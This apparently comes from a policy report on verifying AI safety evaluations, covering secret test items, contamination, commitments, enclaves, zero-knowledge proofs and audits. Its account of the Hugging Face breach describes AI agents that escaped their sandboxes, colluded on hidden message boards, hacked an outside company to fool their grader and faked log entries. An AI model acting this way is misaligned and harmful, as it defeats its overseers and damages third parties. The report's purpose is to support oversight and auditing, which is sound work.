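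Maple and colleagues were more restrictive. They published an overall grade for each model, but reported only averages across models for each type of hazard and each type of jailbreak. They treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst harm it could realistically cause. Among other things, they considered whether attackers were held back mainly by a lack of information or a lack of materials. They had good reason to be cautious, because all eight models have public weights and nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

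For indiscriminate weapons, the team expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for individual models in future, because specialists advised that these would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

For this release, however, Maple and colleagues withheld the detailed results for individual models mainly because they were not accurate enough. They had adopted a rule that results this sensitive need margins of error, but they could not supply adequate ones because they had only 24 original requests per hazard and an automated grader that made more errors than intended. A better test would remove this reason for withholding the results, which is separate from the danger of helping attackers.

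Sometimes a test's main finding is an information hazard. Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI models outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, and that about 90% gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. They acknowledge that this is an attention hazard, since would-be attackers could learn from it that they need less expertise than before. They defend publication under a principle they call "informed openness", arguing that withholding the evidence would hide a rapidly changing risk from the people who have to design safeguards. The paper gives aggregate results without operational detail.

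The defence is persuasive for results of this kind, because an attacker can find out that a chatbot is helpful by using it, whereas a government needs a controlled study to learn how much it helps people in general. The defence is much weaker for publishing the problems or the participants' conversations with the models.

### When developers train on the test

Contamination can ruin a test even when its content is harmless. SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, had 500 tasks based on real bugs in open-source software. The bugs and their fixes were on the public web before the test existed. OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. It also found that, of 138 tasks it examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4% had test cases that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82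 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark, even if the other 362 were sound.

These two faults make each other worse. A test case may, as in SWE-bench Pro, require a detail of the original programmers' fix that the task never mentions. A model that works out its own solution will fail, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. Once models have solved most of the sound tasks, further gains may come from better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

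Training on a safety test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, depending on whether the test measures a dangerous ability or a safeguard. If a developer trains on the answers to a weapons-knowledge test, its model will look more dangerous than it is, and the trigger may apply unnecessarily. Training a model to refuse the prompts in a refusal test will make it look safer than it is, because it may still answer the same requests when they are worded differently.

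A developer could also make a model look safer on a knowledge test by removing only the knowledge the test covers. Marshall and colleagues note that researchers already use one public set of questions on hazardous biology as a target for "unlearning", or training a model to lose particular knowledge. This use is legitimate, but a low score on the same set afterwards is weak evidence that the model has lost related knowledge that the questions do not cover.

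Jailbreak tests have a similar weakness. According to Maple and colleagues, a developer may train a model to recognise the typical form of a jailbreak and refuse the prompt even if the request inside it is harmless. Three of the eight models they tested gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to the plain requests. Such refusals could explain this result, but so could errors by the automated grader, the models' failure to understand the rewritten prompts, or genuine robustness.

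Published questions can even distort the human scores that evaluators compare models against. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on one benchmark early and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

Test authors can protect themselves by keeping some questions private, as Marshall and colleagues did with a set of prompts. If a model refuses the shared prompts much more reliably than comparable unshared ones, its developer has probably trained it on the shared set. MLCommons divides the prompts in its general safety benchmark, more than 24,000 in each language, into a public practice set and a private official set. This lets outsiders see what kind of questions the test contains without letting developers train models on the official ones. However, fewer people can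 find mistakes in private questions, as the errors in FrontierMath showed.

### The comparison with cryptography

Taylor uses his comparison with public cryptographic algorithms to answer the objection that a published test shows an adversary what to evade. NIST used an open process to select new algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, and Taylor thinks people trust the standards because of this openness.

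In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the method lets strangers try to break it before anyone depends on it. In 2022, for example, two researchers in Belgium broke a version of SIKE, one of the candidates in NIST's process, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had adopted SIKE after a private review, people might have begun to rely on it before anyone found the flaw.

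Much of an AI test can be made public without weakening it, just as a cipher can be public if its key stays secret. Publishing the rule that three successes in ten count as having a capability doesn't help a hacker, and critics can find the rule's faults only if they can read it. Where contamination is the concern, it can be enough to keep the questions secret until the test, even if developers know exactly how the test works. NIST tests encryption algorithms in roughly this way. Its requirements are public, but it generates new inputs for the tests, so a vendor cannot pass by storing the answers.

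Replacing test questions is much harder than replacing keys. A computer can generate any number of keys, but Marshall and colleagues needed 15 specialists and three rounds of expert review to produce 542 prompts. If those prompts leaked, replacing them would be slow and expensive.

The comparison between test questions and encryption keys fails when a question is itself dangerous. A key is a random number that gives no access to future messages once its owner has changed it, but a prompt that taught someone how to evade DNA screening would remain useful to that person after the testers had retired it. Openness about methods therefore cannot justify releasing such a prompt.

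Taylor does not discuss this difference, although it affects his own proposal. The public tests he wants from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would begin with biodefence, child safety and tracing the origin of synthetic material. In the first two areas, realistic test questions often should not be published. Maple and colleagues scrutinised the corresponding hazards most closely in their own benchmark.

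Under a narrower version of the proposal, buyers could use evidence from tests without seeing the hazardous questions, provided that someone they trust had checked the questions. Taylor suggests that companies selling AI to federal agencies should have to show which constraints were checked, by what method and within what margin of uncertainty. He compares this with NIST's programme for validating encryption products, which has run since 1995 and, he says, built the market for trustworthy ones.

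The comparison therefore supports publishing some parts of a test and not others:

| Part of the test | Does the comparison support publication? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Yes | It shows which abilities worry the developer, though published frameworks already do |
| Rubric | Yes, for the general criteria | A list of everything a complete dangerous answer must contain could serve as instructions |
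| Scoring code | Usually, after the authors remove any hazardous answers | Developers may train models to satisfy the scorer |
| Aggregate results | Only partly, because they reveal the weaknesses of particular models | Attackers may learn which model or method to use |
| Items | Only if harmless, and preferably after the test has retired them | They may teach something dangerous or enter training data |
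| Transcripts | Only if harmless; refusals and general answers usually are | They may contain the help that the test was looking for |

Test authors disagree about whether to publish their scoring code. Zhu and colleagues intend to publish theirs, which looks for signs of technical detail such as quantities and ordered steps. They found that it sometimes missed useful information expressed in other ways, so a developer could train a model to score better without making its answers safer. Maple and colleagues publish the stages of their grading, the rubric and the measured error rates, but withhold the grading models' identities, prompts and decision thresholds.

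Publishing the grading code lets others find mistakes in it, as they did with the faulty test cases in programming benchmarks. Whoever publishes it could limit gaming by having people regrade a fresh sample of responses for each new model. If the code increasingly rated responses as safer than people did, it would need replacing.

Publishing aggregate results is less like publishing an algorithm than like announcing that a product has a flaw. Security researchers often tell the manufacturer first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Evaluators could do the same for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, although customers choosing between models would lack the information in the meantime. With an open-weight model, a delay doesn't protect copies already in circulation. Evaluators then have to decide how much detail customers and governments need, knowing that attackers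 can use the same detail for as long as those copies exist.

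## Checking results when the test stays secret

An evaluator can keep its test questions secret and still give outsiders reason to believe the result. The simplest way is to have an organisation with no stake in the score hold the questions and run the test. Cryptography or special hardware can reduce how much people have to trust that organisation, but these methods cost more and can fail in ways that are hard for non-specialists to notice.

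### A trusted organisation holds the questions

In a sequestered test, a trusted party keeps the test items from developers and the public and runs the test itself. NIST opened such a testbed in July 2026. Under the NIST (2026) road map, a data provider submits a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the test and publishes the model's name, the task, the metric, and the score with its uncertainty. It treats both submissions as controlled unclassified information, a US category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

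NIST has no model to sell, so its results deserve more trust than a developer's, but its testbed is still very small. It started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tests involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. They do not measure whether a model could help someone do serious harm. In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect a model to perform similarly on new data and tasks. NIST hopes to host hundreds of tests eventually, but it plans to use only unclassified data, which would exclude some tests of weapons knowledge.

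NIST's AI testing centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), worked with Scale AI to build a test closer to that subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale ran it on about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67%. Scale withholds the questions so that models cannot learn the answers. It also sells training data to AI developers, so readers have to trust it to keep the questions out of that data.

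Sequestering a test protects it from the developer only if the evaluator runs the model where the test is kept. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the evaluator instead sends questions to the developer's servers, the developer receives them in plain text. The developer can promise not to store them, as has long been normal, but they could still end up in training data by accident.

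### Experts with clearance

Some tests are too sensitive for an ordinary laboratory. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow the US government to test models in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often supplied models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or its safeguards.

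These experts run tests rather than review tests that others have written. A reviewer with clearance could read a secret test and publish how many items were faulty, whether the items resembled the real danger, and where other reviewers disagreed. But few people hold the necessary clearances, and many of them work for the same government. If that government wrote the test, the reviewers may be reluctant to criticise it, and the public cannot find out whether they were.

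### Fixing a secret in public

A cryptographic commitment lets outsiders check whether anyone has changed a secret file. The evaluator runs the file through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any file into a short code. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. If the evaluator publishes the code today and reveals the file next year, anyone can repeat the calculation and see whether the codes match.

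A good commitment is both binding and hiding, in the terms used by Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. It is *binding* if its author cannot later pass off a different file as the original, and *hiding* if it reveals nothing about the file's contents. A plain hash may fail to hide a short file. If the file contained only the answer to a four-option question, an outsider could hash all four options and see which one matched. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals the number along with the file.

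### A worked example with 500 items

Suppose an evaluator has written 500 secret questions about network attacks. It wants the public to believe the score without reading the questions, and it doesn't want the developer to read them either. It could proceed as follows:

| Step | What it establishes | What people still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The evaluator publishes a separate commitment to each of the 500 items and answers, and publishes the scoring rule and pass mark openly | Nobody can change an item, an answer or the rule afterwards without being noticed | That the items are good, and that the evaluator has not shown them to the developer |
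| 2. The developer publishes a commitment to its model's weights | The developer chose one model before the test | That this is the model it sells |
| 3. Someone runs the test and publishes the score | Nothing, to an outsider who did not watch | That the committed model answered the committed items, and that the score is correct |
| 4. A public source of random numbers selects 50 items | Neither side chose the sample | That neither side could predict or influence the numbers |
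| 5. The evaluator opens those 50 items to a reviewer, who recomputes the codes and publishes the number of faulty items | The 50 items are the ones fixed in step 1, and their quality indicates the quality of the rest | That the reviewer is honest and can recognise a fault |

The commitments show that nobody altered the test, but they don't show that it was good, because five hundred badly worded questions would also produce valid codes. Only the fifth step gives evidence of quality, and the strength of that evidence depends on the sample size.

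If 10% of the items are faulty, the test contains 50 bad items and 450 good ones. The chance that all 50 sampled items are good is

(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (401/451) ≈ 0.4%.

A reviewer would therefore almost certainly see at least one faulty item. If only five items (1%) are faulty, the reviewer has about a 59% chance of seeing none of them. The reviewer would need to read 225 items to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. That is rarely worth the effort, because five faulty items can change the score by at most one percentage point. If all 50 sampled items are good, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 28 of the 500 are faulty.

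Reading 50 items would have been enough to reveal the faults in some well-known benchmarks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, so a reviewer reading 50 would have come across about 15 broken ones. But the calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault, and OpenAI's audit showed that people and AI agents can easily disagree about which tasks are faulty. If the reviewer notices each fault only half the time, the chance that a test with 10% faulty items passes review rises from 0.4% to about 7%.

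The sample should be drawn after the test, because an evaluator that knew it in advance could write those 50 questions carefully and the other 450 carelessly. A lottery draw held after the test could supply the randomness, provided everyone had agreed beforehand how to turn the winning numbers into item numbers. If the evaluator refuses to reveal a selected item, the reviewer should count that item as faulty.

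Either side could also cheat by publishing many commitments and later mentioning only the one that suited it. A public register that gave every commitment a number and a stated purpose would reveal the ones left out.

The method uses up little of the test as long as the reviewer keeps the 50 items confidential. If the evaluator published them, ten rounds would use up the whole test. As a compromise, the evaluator could publish a few harmless items so that the public can judge the reviewer's standards.

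### Running the test inside secure hardware

Step 3 is the weak point in the example, because somebody has to bring the questions and the model together. Secure hardware can do this without revealing either side's secrets to the other. A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer should be unable to read it.

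In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a report, called an *attestation*, that lists the hashes of all the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. They wait until these checks are done before uploading the weights and the questions through encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test and releases the aggregate scores, and then the host shuts it down, which destroys the key to its memory.

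Hashes mean little to someone who does not know what the software does. Most of the software therefore has to be built from public source code, which anyone can rebuild to get exactly the same hash. If the host has substituted something else, one honest person can expose it by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Chip makers write the lowest layers and do not make them public, so everyone has to trust the manufacturer for those.

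Developers and evaluators may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues let each side black out the sensitive parts, provided the enclave ensures that the hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator cannot read the developer's hidden code but can be fairly confident that it doesn't copy the test questions.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version with staff from Anthropic and the UK's testing body, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The procedure took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing the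 evaluation, reviewing it and agreeing to it.

The earlier trial protected nothing secret. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test that did, using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models from the previous year. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, used private prompts from MLCommons' general safety benchmark. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

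This is the most important practical result so far, because two organisations entrusted real secrets to the system. But Google supplied both the model and the cloud computers. Trask and colleagues explain that an enclave stays private unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. The evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from Google, so they depended more heavily on the chip makers. An evaluator could get better protection by insisting on another company's cloud. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud.

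Enclaves also fail through ordinary mistakes in the software around them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits of a service that processes WhatsApp messages with AI inside enclaves from AMD and NVIDIA. The audit found 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that attackers might have been able to get round the privacy protections. One lesson was never to trust data that the attestation does not cover, because a genuine attestation can still omit a file that an attacker has changed. Evaluators who adopt enclaves will therefore need specialists to audit the set-up, and the public will have to trust those specialists or read their reports.

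Speed looks like less of an obstacle than it did. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* called for significant efficiency improvements before confidential evaluations could work for frontier models. NVIDIA has since reported very little slowdown when running an open model with 397 billion parameters in its chips' confidential mode. These are NVIDIA's own figures, and they cover only running the model, not the work of getting two organisations to agree. When a model is spread over many chips, the timing of communication between them might also leak information, a problem the 2024 team listed for further research.

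Even when a double-blind test works as intended, the evaluator cannot read the model's attempts afterwards if only aggregate scores leave the enclave. Such an evaluator would have missed the cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, unless its code inside the enclave had checked for it. Long tasks in which a model uses tools are therefore harder to test this way than lists of questions.

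Enclaves could also help people who care less about secrecy than about whether the stated test produced the stated score, a use that *Attestable Audits* (2025) emphasises. The signed report could include hashes of the weights and the test items, which anyone could compare with the commitments from steps 1 and 2. If the hashes matched and the hardware vendor was trustworthy, outsiders would have evidence that the committed model had taken the committed test.

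The US government is exploring the same approach. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced joint research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

### Proofs that do not depend on a chip maker

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI test, the statement might be that a model whose weights match the developer's published commitment gives a particular answer to a particular question. The developer's software translates the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations, then produces a short file that would be practically impossible to create if the equations did not hold. Readers who check the file need to trust standard cryptographic assumptions, but not the developer, a cloud company or a chip maker.

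South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a general tool for this. It converts a model into equations, proves each answer separately, and bundles the proofs with the hash of the weights. Readers can then calculate the model's accuracy themselves. A complete bundle for a test on recognising handwritten digits was under 100 megabytes. The team tried several kinds of model, and the most relevant was a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2. Proving a language model's answers takes a lot of computation because the model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and each token needs its own proof.

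*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to training. The developer commits to its training data and uses public randomness to set the order in which the data is used. It then proves that training on this data produced the committed weights. Afterwards, an outsider can ask a question about the data or the model, such as whether a copyrighted work was in the training set, and receive an answer with a proof.

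Audits by this method cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Most of the cost comes from producing the proofs. For an image model with a few million parameters, proving one training step on a single image took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on numerical precision. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. These figures are two years old and are a poor guide to what newer proof systems can do, but they show why researchers started with small models.

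Zero-knowledge proofs are of limited use for a secret test because they protect the developer's secrets rather than the evaluator's. Whoever produces the proof needs both the weights and the questions, so if the developer produces it, the developer sees the questions even if the public doesn't. The two sides could in principle compute the result jointly while each keeps its own data, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even a small image model this way, with protection against cheating, might cost $450,000 in network charges. Another option is to produce the proof inside an enclave. A hardware failure could then expose the questions, but it could not make a false score look correct.

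### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A mathematically sound proof can still be misleading about a model. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes for certifying models cryptographically and found six at least partly vulnerable to a developer that knows the test data in advance. Such a developer can prepare its training data so that a model trained honestly on it passes the test but behaves badly on similar questions. In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the data used for certification and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Simple statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the manipulation.

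In these cases, the cryptography proved what its designers claimed, that a particular model had passed a particular test. The mistake was to assume that the result would hold for other data. Several of the six schemes are described too vaguely for a firm verdict, but count as vulnerable because their designers apparently meant to use public datasets. The experiments show that a certificate is weak evidence if the developer has seen the test questions. They dealt with properties such as accuracy and fairness, so they do not show how often anyone has cheated on a safety test.

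Luck and colleagues' remedy is to use test data independent of both the model and its training data. The worked example satisfies this if the developer commits to its model before it can learn anything about the questions. If the developer learned a substantial part of the test during the first run, the evaluator has to write new questions for the next model. Enclaves can reduce the need for new questions by hiding the existing ones from the developer, which then cannot prepare for them, so the evaluator can use them again.

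### The model in use

Even if every step works and the public has good evidence that the committed model obtained the published score on a sound test, the developer could still sell a different model. It might have an innocent reason, such as releasing a cheaper version a month later, but the score would no longer apply to the model customers use.

South and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which customers can challenge the developer to prove that the committed weights produced an answer they received. Proving every answer would take a lot of computation, but random challenges can be effective because the developer doesn't know which answers people will question. If the developer used another model for 1% of requests, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it. This works only if the model is small enough for the developer to produce the proofs and the developer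 can reproduce answers that involved some randomness.

Attestation might serve the same purpose for a service that runs entirely inside enclaves, because the customer's software could check the hash of the weights before sending a request. Fingerprinting techniques, by contrast, recognise a model from its answers alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* says these may be able to detect significant changes to the weights, but that researchers need to understand the techniques' limits better.

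The same weights can perform differently in a different harness, as Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. A developer would therefore have to commit to its instructions, tools and safety filters as well as its weights, and publish a new commitment whenever it changed any of them. Even then, a customer with a better harness could get more out of the model than the test showed.

### Models that nobody has declared

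A commitment also provides no information about models the developer has not mentioned. A company could submit a harmless model for testing while using a more dangerous one internally, and every proof about the harmless one would still be valid.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how countries might check each other's compliance with AI treaties, distinguishes declared from undeclared uses of large-scale computing. For declared uses, inspectors check that the models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims and that the evaluation results are right. Commitments, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can help with these checks. For undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for everything the known data centres do and establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

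Even at a known data centre, a small gap in the accounts could hide a large training run. If a data centre performs 10²⁷ operations in a year and its operator can account for 95% of them, the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ are five times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Inspectors would need to be very precise to rule out a secret training run, and more precise as data centres grew.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical measures until much more research is done. The measures that rely on people need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on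 how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are. The proposals apply only to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so they would not cover a developer who modifies an existing model on a smaller scale.

Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar view of the present in an Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. They judge that if states adopted rules on data-centre computing today, they could not verify compliance, but that they probably could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build at least one data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted. The report uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many small sites. It is not fully independent of the RAND paper, because Miles Brundage of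 AVERI is an author of both.

These assessments concern rival states that want to hide what they are doing. A government can demand documents from a company on its own territory, question its staff under penalty of law and inspect its premises. It can therefore look for undeclared models without waiting for new hardware, although it will still depend on the company's records and on employees willing to talk.

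## Records, outside audits and legal duties to publish

A government looking for a model that a company has hidden will usually have to start with the company's own records, and so will an auditor checking whether the company kept its promises about the models it declared. To be useful to either, the records must let someone who was not involved in a decision reconstruct it, including when the decision was to do nothing.

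### What a record has to contain

Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its model after three successful network attacks in ten attempts, and a year later an auditor asks whether the release broke the company's framework. The auditor would need:

- the exact version of the model, harness and safeguards that the engineers tested, and of those the company released
- the log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones
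- the name or role of the person who approved the release, the date, and the evidence that person had seen
- the version of the framework in force that day, and the rule in it that the person applied
- any exception to the rule, with the reason for it, who granted it and when it expired

Software can collect the first two automatically, but someone has to write down the others, and an auditor needs those to tell whether a trigger worked. If a framework has never delayed a release, the company's models may all have been safe, or someone may have granted an exception every time.

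In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents. According to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review, the agencies want developers to keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that an investigator could use to reconstruct what an agent did, which tools it called and how it reasoned. Developers should also preserve the model's weights, the test environment and any actions the system rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Leaders should start a run only when satisfied with the risk. If they decide to resume after an incident, they should document the decision and the risk they accepted.

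The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so breaks the limits its operator set. If an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the behaviour as instructed, so it doesn't count as a control incident. The practices also cover near misses, which are worth recording because they often come before control incidents, as they did at OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

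### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach

The breach is a good test of how much records can show, because OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both worked from OpenAI's logs and published their accounts on the same day, 26 August 2026.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a given flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass used the server to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

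Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, which the company lists in its technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

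The chronology is fairly candid, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it omits much of what an auditor would need to judge the decision of 27 June. OpenAI reports the advice but not which rule the staff applied, who had the authority to stop a run, or whether that person knew about the sighting in May. It also writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it more than a week earlier. An auditor with the original messages could find out where the information stopped. If OpenAI had no rule for stopping a test, that would also be an important finding, because the staff would have had no trigger to apply.

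Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym lets developers use its standard prompts or write their own, so without the prompt, readers cannot tell how far OpenAI's instructions encouraged the agents to keep trying. Forlini found OpenAI's report less technical than the report Hugging Face published in July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

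### What outside investigators could establish

Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

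The logs also changed the public explanation of the attack. Many press accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the test's answers, and OpenAI's report says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant solutions. METR found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could already produce the answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and fool it. Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed that motive.

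METR checked whether OpenAI had handed over everything relevant by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It estimated that its transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that they captured a little over 90% of that activity because many had gaps. Any auditor can use the same method when two systems have recorded the same events separately. On its first two visits, METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could hardly have used those to estimate how many agents used the board without joining the attack. After METR objected to the gaps, OpenAI supplied the larger set.

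METR could not establish several other things:

- *Whether OpenAI responded properly.* OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test. The agreement excluded the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies, so nobody independent has published a judgement on the decision of 27 June.
- *What happened before and after.* The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been using message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
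- *Why the agents behaved this way.* METR could not run the internal model that led the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. How the behaviour arose in training was also out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should cover this and might take weeks or months.
- *Whether the logs were complete and genuine.* Agents had faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a successful one might leave no trace. Agents had also gained administrator access to the message board's server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied its contents. METR considers it unlikely that they altered the messages but cannot rule it out.

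The last problem is unusual because the software under examination was trying to falsify its own records, whereas financial auditors worry about managers falsifying the books. To address this, the October practices recommend that developers keep agents away from logs and monitors. A developer could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each day's logs, which would reveal any later change but not an entry that an agent had faked from the start.

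METR also had far more text than three people could read, so it relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and METR expects that they made errors it did not catch. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The October practices recommend that people verify the key facts and that developers cross-check them with models from another family.

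OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of its scope and terms. OpenAI also limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. It also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings.

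A commenter in the forum discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticized OpenAI for demanding restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a law requiring companies to give investigators access to incidents above a severity fixed in advance, like the access of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. The NTSB can compel a manufacturer to hand over evidence. It lets manufacturers help gather facts, but writes the analysis itself. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so a company has less reason to resist an investigation. An investigator of AI incidents would need a statute to get the same powers.

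Lawsuits can have other effects on what a company lets outsiders see. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security firm, to assist its outside lawyers. In the National Law Review, Frances Green, a lawyer, advises companies to put incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can claim legal privilege, the right to withhold certain communications from a court. This is ordinary legal advice, but following it may leave auditors unable to see a company's most honest analysis of an incident.

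### Four levels of audit

METR and Redwood investigated after the harm, but in January 2026 Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors had proposed a system for checking companies beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, a company that told the truth about poor safeguards could still get a bad report, because the auditor also judges whether its practices are good enough.

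The audit covers the whole company, including models used only internally. The Hugging Face breach supports this choice because the model that led it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's products would not have seen that model.

Since no audit can rule out every error, Brundage and his co-authors want each one to state its level of assurance. They describe four:

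| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards switched on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
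| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | Problems in other areas; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any system or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
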